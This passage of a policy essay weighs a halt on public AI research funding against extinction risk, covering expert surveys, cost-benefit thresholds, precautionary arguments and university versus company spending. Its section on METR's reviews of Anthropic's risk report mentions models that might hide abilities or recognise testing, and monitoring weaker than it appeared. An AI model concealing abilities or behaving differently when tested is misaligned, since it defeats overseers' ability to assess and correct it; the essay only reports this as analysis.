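His example was deep learning, the method behind modern AI, which came from many years of steady funding for basic research. He guessed that this research had cost less in total than one B-1 bomber, and he called disrupting such funding "eating the seed corn".

He made a similar case in a 2026 Scientific American interview, *Geoffrey Hinton*. He called on the US government to restore the grants it had awarded and then cut off, and said that revolutionary innovations typically come from graduate students working in good groups at leading universities. He also spoke of AI's "extraordinary risks".

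A supporter of a halt could treat these remarks as an admission that helps their case. If modest grants produced deep learning, public money helped create the technology Hinton now fears, and he says a graduate student may well produce the next breakthrough. Hinton was defending basic science as a whole, but he chose AI as his example of how much basic science can achieve.

His position is still consistent, partly because of timing. He expects the damage from lost funding to show in about twenty years, and he has called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". Both are rough figures from interviews, but if they are even roughly right, much of the effect of a halt would come too late. He also expects America to lose its lead, in which case the research would continue elsewhere.

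Hinton also does not think people will stop developing AI. He told Stewart that the possible benefits were too great, so people should put "huge effort" into developing it safely, although they might fail. He expects countries to compete to make AI smarter but share what they learn about keeping it from taking over, since none of them wants that to happen. A halt on all AI grants would remove one source of money for research on preventing a takeover.

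He is less sure whether the world would be better off without AI. Asked if he would go back in time and stop its development, he said he did not know (Ma, 2025). He explained that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can do "tremendous good" in health care and education.

### Whether a halt is worth pressing for

The harm a halt would do is a weak objection for someone who believes the danger is as large as Hinton suggests. Lowering the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9% would save, on average, about eight million of the eight billion people now alive. A signatory who thought a halt would achieve even that would find it hard to reject one on the grounds that some laboratories would close.

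A better objection is that a halt might not lower the risk, and might even raise it by taking money from safety research and leaving more of the field to companies. The size of the danger gives a signatory no reason to favour a halt if they have no idea whether halting would raise or lower the risk. Most of the disagreement between a worried signatory and a supporter of a halt is therefore about what the halt would do.

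Even a signatory who expects a small benefit from a funding halt need not campaign for one. Time and credibility are limited, and someone who thinks the danger comes from a handful of companies may prefer to use both to push for a moratorium that binds those companies. Supporters of a halt can answer that professors have more influence over grants than over companies, and can ask for both measures.

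The campaign could also backfire. Cowen predicted that the more often people used the word "extinction", the more likely national security officials were to take charge of AI policy, and their priority is to defeat foreign adversaries. He agrees with them that the United States needs to dominate in AI, and considers this a reason to speed up research. If a researcher persuaded a government that AI was powerful enough to kill everyone, the government might spend more on capabilities research.

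### Insincere signatories and false warnings

Some critics infer from the signatories' conduct that they do not mean what they say, and others infer that the warning is false. Even if the signatories are insincere, that is little evidence that the warning is false.

Critics have suggested several motives for insincere warnings. National Review's *AI Apocalypticism Is a Thinly Veiled Fund-Raising Pitch* points to the pause letter's request for public money for safety research. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said large technology companies were exaggerating the danger to squash competition from open-source developers, according to Business Insider. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggests that established companies could use the fear to obtain regulations that they can afford to meet and new competitors cannot. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and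 Bengio, said the two were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open research, which does not imply that either was lying.

A desire for grants could explain why a professor who signed a warning does not ask for a funding halt, but not why others gave up something for their beliefs. Coxon left his job at Anthropic. The science writer Philip Ball, who rejects the warnings in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, acknowledges that Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Bengio said "you could say I feel lost" when he spoke about his life's work (Pringle, 2023, *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*).

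If some signatories do not believe the warning, they should not count as experts who fear extinction, and the list of names is less impressive. The argument from power-seeking would be no stronger or weaker, because whether AI could cause extinction depends on what future systems can do and whether people can control them, and neither depends on anyone's motives for signing a letter.

Insincerity could count against the warning as evidence of what experts privately believe. If an engineer says a bridge is about to collapse but drives her children across it every day, there is reason to suspect that she thinks it is safe, and her private opinion is worth something because she is an engineer. But if the bridge is the only way off an island, her driving across it is much weaker evidence of what she thinks. Researchers who keep their grants may also have reasons other than disbelief. They may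 think a halt would achieve nothing, or they may need the money.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. Philip Ball objects that commentators assumed the people who build AI must know best. Hinton himself told Stewart that "nobody has any idea what's going to happen" once machines are smarter than people, and that those who make predictions, including him, rely on gut feelings.

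## Whether the warnings are strong enough to justify a halt

Few officials can judge the technical arguments about AI themselves, so a government has to decide how far to trust the people who make them. Signatures on a warning are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe, because people choose whether to sign. Surveys are better because the organisers choose whom to ask, although researchers still choose whether to answer.

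### What AI researchers tell surveys

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in the newest survey, which asked about policy, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is closer to what the signatories demand of companies than to a funding halt, and "slowing" could mean a delay of a few weeks or much longer.

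The best-documented probabilities come from an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 essay on slowing AI down, led the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

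The organisers randomly assigned several versions of the extinction question to different respondents. In the most general version, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large figures.

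The median answer was 10% for a narrower version of the question, limited to extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control AI. That outcome cannot be more likely than the general one that includes it, so the higher figure probably comes from the wording. A government should treat 5% as a sign that researchers take the possibility seriously, but should not base decisions on the exact number.

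Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that many respondents were both optimistic and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority.

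Because 85% of the people contacted did not answer, those who did might have been more worried than the rest. AI Impacts answers this well by noting that respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The result therefore did not come from enthusiasts for the subject. But this raises a doubt about the estimate, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. The median was also at least 5% in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys, before most of the public had heard of the issue.

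Researchers sound much less worried about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that only 3% raised it as a concern in a University College London survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues. The survey was about 50% larger than the AI Impacts one, but its response rate was only 4%. The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still name misinformation first when asked an open question about AI if they think misinformation is nearly certain.

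Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many skilled researchers knew little about the arguments for existential risk. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the argument from power-seeking. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with the arguments. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them, and a single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

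Grace and colleagues acknowledge that being good at building AI does not make someone good at predicting it. Their respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while the AI experts who took part gave 3%. However, the superforecasters' record on AI was no better. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

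### The estimates of September 2026

Most of the individual estimates that caused alarm in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, are higher than the survey median. Besides Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios also reported older estimates, including one from Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

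Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, are less worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their mean estimate in March 2026 as a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points. ("P(doom)" is researchers' slang for the probability that AI brings catastrophe.)

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
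|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |
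| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |

These figures describe different events over different periods, so averaging them makes no sense. Amodei's "really, really badly" might include disasters that most people survive. Paul Christiano gave no number, and his warning applies only if companies build superintelligence without better alignment methods. Axios notes that a researcher who says 10% may mean little more than that they are extremely uncertain.

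### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Some evidence concerns the systems themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering its models from February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways this rating could be wrong. The models might have hidden abilities or recognise when someone is testing them, and a larger model might suddenly behave differently.

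METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

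The review was light. Its three authors worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

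Both reviews cover one company's models in one month, so they do not contradict Hubinger's estimate for the next decade. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the risk could rise as models improve, unless safeguards improve too.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics object first that there is no agreed method for estimating these probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. For extinction by AI there are no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters' numbers express only their feelings about the risk.

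People who take the danger seriously concede much of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "to put it generously, nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the probability of catastrophe into four steps and finds that nobody had yet asked experts to estimate any of them.

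The objection applies to low estimates as much as high ones. In one scenario in the same paper, associated there with Yann LeCun, the chance of doom is below 0.01%, and that figure has no better method behind it than Hubinger's. AI Impacts replies that a government cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate or speed up a technology is already a bet on how it will turn out. Researchers' guesses can at least show that some people who work on AI are worried.

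A second objection is that the warnings serve a commercial interest. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, so this objection does not explain his warning. Nor does it explain the 2016 survey, which found a median of at least 5% five years before Anthropic was founded. Sceptics may have commercial interests too, since companies also gain when the public thinks their products are safe.

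Forlini's stronger complaint is that Coxon's warning was vague. Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no law. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, observed that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. A warning about systems that do not exist yet can hardly include proof, so its vagueness does not show that it is false. But the vagueness makes Coxon's post a poor guide to which research to stop or which grants to refuse.

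Other sceptics accept that the danger may be real one day but want governments to deal with more urgent harms first. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' fear that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that policymakers should devote most of their time and energy to such problems. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician, and plenty of time to solve the alignment problem.

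That argument is now out of date. Brookings also said that developing generally intelligent systems before solving alignment would be "extremely risky", so its case for waiting depended on those systems being far off. By October 2026, one of Anthropic's critics had complained, among other things, that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei treated this as ordinary business.

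Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more current case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think people and organisations will adapt to it slowly, which will limit how fast it changes society. A drug designed by AI, for example, would still have to go through clinical trials. They also see a growing gap between AI's rapidly improving performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents try to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

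If they are right, runaway self-improvement is less likely than Christiano fears, and governments will have more time to respond. Their argument is weaker against dangers that do not require society to adopt AI widely, such as a few people using it to design a biological weapon. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they want society to become more resilient to misuse and failure. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, though they grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

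The evidence supports taking the possibility of extinction seriously but leaves its probability uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. A government can still ask how much that uncertainty matters to the decision about halting funding.

### When a halt would be worth its cost

The usual rule for decisions under uncertainty is to compare expected gains with expected losses. A halt is worth it if

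*(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss if the catastrophe happens) > (benefits forgone)*

To use the rule, a government has to put a dollar value on human lives, which American agencies do routinely when they write safety regulations. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million per life. It reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

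Multiplying $13.7 million by about 8 billion people gives $1.1 × 10^17, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt would cost society $3.3 billion a year in forgone benefits for ten years, or $33 billion in total. Dividing that total by $1.1 × 10^17 gives 3 × 10^-7, so on these numbers a halt is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 3 in 10 million.

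The inputs are open to dispute. Scaling the value of a life to local incomes would raise the threshold to about 2 in a million, because average income worldwide is about one-sixth of the American level. If the benefits forgone were a hundred times larger, the original threshold would rise to 3 in 100,000. Counting the people who would otherwise live in future centuries would make the threshold far lower. It is also doubtful whether a value based on small risks to individuals applies to the death of everyone, since no amount of money could compensate for that.

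The threshold stays small under all of these changes, so the dispute about probabilities matters less. Someone who accepts the survey median of 5% should favour a halt if it would remove more than six millionths of the danger. Someone who puts the danger at 0.01% should favour a halt if it would remove 0.3% of it. A sceptic could therefore support a halt that a worried signatory opposes, if they disagree about how much it would reduce the danger.

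### Whether a halt would lower the risk or raise it

The same calculation can also count against a halt. If a halt raised the probability of extinction by 3 in 10 million, for instance by ending safety research that companies would not replace, it would cause $33 billion of expected harm in addition to the $33 billion of lost benefits. And if spending another $33 billion on university research would lower the risk by more than 3 in 10 million, the same rule would justify spending it.

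The calculation also depends on how confident officials are that a halt would lower the risk rather than raise it. Suppose they think a halt would change the risk by one in a million. If they consider both directions equally likely, the expected change is zero and the halt would waste $33 billion. They would need to be at least 65% confident that it would lower the risk for it to be worth its cost. If the effect were ten times larger in either direction, 51.5% confidence would be enough.

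Because extinction would be so bad, the decision depends almost entirely on whether a halt would make it slightly more or less likely. The surveys cannot settle this, since the 2023 respondents disagreed about whether slower progress would be better.

The example also leaves out that a halt's cost and its effect on the risk both depend on how much it slows AI. A halt that barely slowed AI might cost only $33 billion, but it would probably do little to reduce the risk. One that slowed AI a great deal would reduce the risk more, but it would also delay whatever medicines and economic growth AI might bring, which could be worth many trillions of dollars. A supporter therefore cannot assume both the low cost of the first halt and the large reduction in risk of the second.

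### The precautionary principle

Some people think governments should not calculate at all when the stakes are this high and the probabilities this uncertain. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which is part of many environmental laws and treaties. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

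This version is enough to rebut one bad argument against a halt, that governments should wait for proof. But it applies only to cost-effective measures, and nobody can tell whether a halt is cost-effective without estimating its effects.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, for example, would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe. Under the same rule, a laboratory seeking a grant would have to show that its project does not add to the danger. A team that uses AI to read X-rays could probably do so, but someone who proves theorems about machine learning could not, because nobody knows how others will use a theorem.

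The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because every option carries risks. A rule that requires laboratories to prove their research is safe should also require governments to prove that stopping it is safe. A government could not prove this if some of the research might help people keep control of AI.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower principle, that a government should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He would apply it only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, when the gains from taking the risk matter comparatively little, and when the other options could end in disaster. The first condition arguably holds for AI. But the principle works best when one option rules out the disaster, and a funding halt does not, since companies could still build superintelligence with their own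 money. The worst outcome is extinction with or without a halt, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either. It supports a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence much more strongly, if governments could enforce one.

### Acting on tiny probabilities

A threshold of 3 in 10 million may seem like a reason to distrust the calculation. If a large enough loss can justify acting on any probability, however small, anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a dialogue Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal doubts the promise, but the mugger can always make the reward large enough to outweigh his doubt.

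One answer to Pascal's mugger is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, as most people do in daily life. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any consistent way of avoiding the mugger has strange consequences. At some point, a person who follows it must refuse a very slightly lower chance of success, however much better the prize. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

The danger from AI is not a case of this kind, because neither 5% nor 0.38% is a tiny probability. The difference a halt would make may be tiny, but people often act on differences that small. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that a voter's chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election was about 1 in 60 million on average, and about 1 in 10 million in the most closely contested states. Many people vote partly because the result matters to hundreds of millions of others.

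However, a voter knows which candidate the vote helps and can estimate from polls and past elections how close the result will be. A government has no comparable evidence about a funding halt. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk in models the company could examine directly, so nobody could measure a change of 3 in 10 million caused by cutting university budgets. A government would have to rely on an argument about how grants affect the danger, and if that argument were wrong, a halt could have no effect or increase the danger. The lack of evidence that a halt would reduce the danger matters more than the small size of the estimated effect.

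### Economists and philosophers on delaying AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled the choice between growth and survival in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year for as long as society uses it, but each year of use brings a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses when to stop and keeps the income it has reached. Jones assumed that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

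As people become richer, another 10% of income adds less to their well-being, while they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop when the yearly gain no longer makes up for the yearly risk. When that happens depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time incomes are about 55 times higher and the chance that everyone has died is about one in three. If the value of extra income falls somewhat faster, as many economists think, society should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 4%. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because they would then be weighing lives lost against lives extended.

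The switch in this model turns off all AI, but a funding halt would stop only a small part of the research. The model is more useful for showing how much reasonable people can disagree about delay even when they agree on the risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of national output each year on reducing the risk could be justified, even ignoring the benefits to future generations, provided the spending was reasonably effective. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American output per head in a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* also found that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety research. Both results support spending more public money on safety research, which is one kind of AI research.

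The case for a halt depends heavily on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered all the people who might live if humanity spread through space. Every year of delay in getting there loses a vast number of possible lives, but extinction loses all of them. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, almost any delay that makes AI safer is worth it.

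In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom counted only people who are already alive. About 60 million people die each year, and he assumed that a superintelligence under human control could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he estimated that this might rise to about 1,400. In his simplest comparison, building superintelligence at once would increase their expected remaining lifespan unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 97%.

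That comparison leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. About 0.75% of the people now alive would die during each year of waiting, so on Bostrom's assumptions a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points. This is about 25,000 times the threshold in the $33 billion example. The difference comes from assuming that the halt would delay superintelligence by a year and that superintelligence would nearly abolish natural death. For a reader who doubts the second assumption, the threshold would be much lower.

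When Bostrom allowed for progress in safety, he often found it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Halting university grants would do nearly the opposite of what he found best, slowing early research while leaving companies free to deploy a finished system whenever they liked.

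## How much publicly funded university research adds to the danger

A funding halt can lower the risk of extinction only if publicly funded research brings dangerous AI closer. Some of the boldest claims that public funding advances AI come from people who want more of it. In their University of Chicago article against budget cuts, Willett and Hoffmann wrote that generative AI "sprouted from NSF-funded fundamental university research". If they are right, supporters of a halt can fairly ask what today's grants will lead to. But companies now spend so much on AI that public money may make little difference.

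### Public and private spending

US agencies had about $4.2 billion for AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). About $2.4 billion was for programmes devoted to AI and the rest for AI work within other computing programmes. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $98 for every dollar of federal AI research funding. The plans Fortune reported in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for that year.

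| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research | Fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion |
| The NSF's part of it | Fiscal 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| Capital spending of four US companies | 2025 | $410 billion |
| UK government AI contracts | 2024 | $0.45 billion |
| German government AI contracts | 2024 | $0.21 billion |
| Chinese state funds' investment in AI companies | 2000–2023 | $184 billion |

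The foreign figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and are hard to compare with the American ones. The British and German sums leave out research grants, for which Stanford HAI found no systematic data. The Chinese sum is an estimate of what government investment funds put into companies, so it is a poor measure of university funding. The European Commission says it spends about €1 billion a year on AI. Canada promised C$2.4 billion over several years in its 2024 budget, most of it for computing power.

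Even the American figure depends on what counts as AI research. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the agency spent $636 million on AI in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council put it at $825 million, and Stanford HAI's figures imply about $1.9 billion in grants. The council's total omits classified programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*.

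Much of the $4.2 billion does not go to university computer science departments. The National Institutes of Health account for 30% of it and the military for about 20%. Widder (2026) notes in *IMHO* that about 80% of the NSF's money goes to colleges and universities. If that share holds for AI, universities receive around $700 million of the NSF's AI money each year.

The ratio of 98 to 1 is misleading mainly because the two sums buy different things. Capital spending buys computers and buildings, many of which serve customers instead of training new models, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Grants mostly pay people, whose discoveries can make the computers more useful. If university research let the four companies get 1% more out of what they bought in 2025, the gain would be worth $4.1 billion to them, nearly the whole federal AI research budget. Any company can also use published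 ideas for free.

It is fairer to compare only research spending. In a July 2026 report to the president in *Science*, White House science adviser Kratsios (2026) put American companies' research and development spending at around $700 billion a year, more than triple what government and higher education spend together. That figure covers every industry, and much of it goes to late-stage product development. He also found that companies' spending on basic research has grown quickly over the past two decades and now rivals the government's.

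### Universities' share of models and computing power

Universities train almost none of the leading models. Of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI identified in 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advances the state of the art, matters historically or attracts many citations. It picks the models by hand, so the list doesn't include every model, but the gap between companies and universities is too wide for that to matter much.

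Academics also have far less computing power. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer for AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100, the standard unit for comparing AI computing capacity. Stanford HAI estimates the world's total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so researchers across Britain share a machine with about 0.03% of it. In the United States, an NSF pilot programme gives researchers access to advanced computers and cloud services that they would otherwise have little hope of paying for.

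Halting public grants would therefore stop hardly any frontier training runs. But Epoch AI counts models only by who trained them, so it credits the company even when a model is built around an idea from a university.

### How university research reaches frontier AI

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in June 2017. Kratsios uses it as an example of what corporate laboratories can invent, but *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn* (Goldman, 2025) credits Kyunghyun Cho, now a professor at New York University, with work that led to it.

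In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working in Montreal to improve machine translation. Existing programs turned each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and handled long sentences poorly. The three researchers' program instead drew on the most relevant words of the original each time it produced a new word, a method now called attention. Less than three years later, a Google team built the transformer almost entirely out of attention, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

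The Montreal researchers' work on attention is strong evidence that university ideas reach frontier AI, but it gives less support to an American funding halt. The researchers thanked Canadian public funders, whose money the US government does not control. Google was also working on neural translation, and its researchers published a rival system the same month. They might have developed attention themselves a year or two later.

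Universities also train the people who build frontier systems. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, John Schulman worked on a way to train a system by trial and error without letting any single update change its behaviour too much. The Navy, the Army and DARPA helped pay for the research, which he and his colleagues published in 2015. He co-founded OpenAI that December, within months of publication. In 2017 he and others there simplified the method, and OpenAI used the new version to train ChatGPT, which it released to the public seven years after the original paper.

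A halt could at first send more people like Schulman to companies. Cho told Goldman that grants often cover most of academic researchers' salaries, with universities sometimes paying just 5–10%, and that cuts may lead more PhDs to leave for industry. Companies would face a shortage only later, as fewer students completed doctorates. According to a summary of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), however, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia instead of industry.

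Free software can spread faster than ideas or people. FlashAttention is one of the clearest cases of public money speeding up capabilities research. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford released it in May 2022, with support from the NSF and other federal agencies. The program computes attention with far fewer slow transfers between parts of a chip's memory, and the team used it to train one standard language model 15% faster than the previous speed record. By March 2023 it was part of PyTorch, the free software that most AI developers use.

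Datasets can take much longer to have an effect. Scientists founded the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, in 1971. More than 60,000 experimentalists have contributed to it, according to Kratsios, and Google DeepMind relied on it to build AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures with high accuracy in 2020. To prevent AlphaFold by restricting its data, a government would have had to stop biologists from sharing their results about 50 years earlier.

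Nobody has measured how much later frontier AI would arrive without American grants, but the delay can be roughly estimated from a few assumptions. Suppose that half of the progress at the frontier comes from new ideas and half from more computing power, and that American grants supply a tenth of the new ideas, counting only those that companies would not soon find themselves. Ending the grants would then slow progress by 5%. If companies could draw on earlier research and graduates for the first five years, so that progress slowed only after that, frontier AI would be about three months behind after ten years. If grants supplied a third of the new ideas, the delay would be about ten months.

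FlashAttention suggests that a five-year lag is too long for some kinds of research. On the other hand, companies are handing more of their research to AI systems, which makes them less dependent on universities. The calculation also treats all grants alike, although some fund safety research that might help people control whatever the companies build.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

Britain cut public funding for AI in the 1970s because a distinguished scientist thought the field was failing. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. In his 1973 report, he concluded that the field had not produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows so quickly with the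 size of a problem that methods which work on toy examples fail on real ones.

The council then withdrew most of its support, and AI research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The cuts lasted about a decade. In 1983, after Japan announced an ambitious plan to build intelligent computers, the British government launched the Alvey programme, which put £350 million of public and industry money into computing research, including AI.

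Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the report appeared. He finished in 1978, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the University of California, San Diego, where he worked with the psychologist David Rumelhart. In 1986 the two of them and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, widely known. Britain's cuts may have helped move Hinton to the United States, where he continued the same work.

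Hinton's career alone cannot show how much research moved abroad, and he might have gone to America anyway. But the British case shows that a government can shrink its university research for years by withdrawing grants, and that fear of a foreign rival can end the policy. It is hard to tell whether the cuts delayed AI worldwide. DARPA also reduced its support for AI in the mid-1970s, and progress slowed in what researchers now call the first AI winter. This gives supporters of a halt some evidence that cuts in several countries at once might slow a field. But computers at the time were also far too weak for the methods that later succeeded.

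Halting public funding today would probably slow AI less than the cuts of the 1970s did. Companies did very little AI research then, so a laboratory that lost its grant had few other sources of funding. Now, a researcher who loses a grant can join a company with far more computing power than any university.

### The American science cuts of 2025–2026

The United States has recently withdrawn money from university science on a much larger scale, again for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. Besides terminating grants, the NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research over the past year, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, estimates that the administration froze about $3 billion in approved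 research grants across the government, according to Bunch's *Trump wants smarter computers, dumber people*. In the center's analysis, *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding*, Grawert (2026) warns that such cuts could set American technology back decades.

Congress gave the NSF's research account the same amount in 2026 as in 2024, but the agency divided it differently. By Widder's count, its six traditional research directorates, including computer science, lost $860 million (16%), while the directorate that turns research into technology gained 46%.

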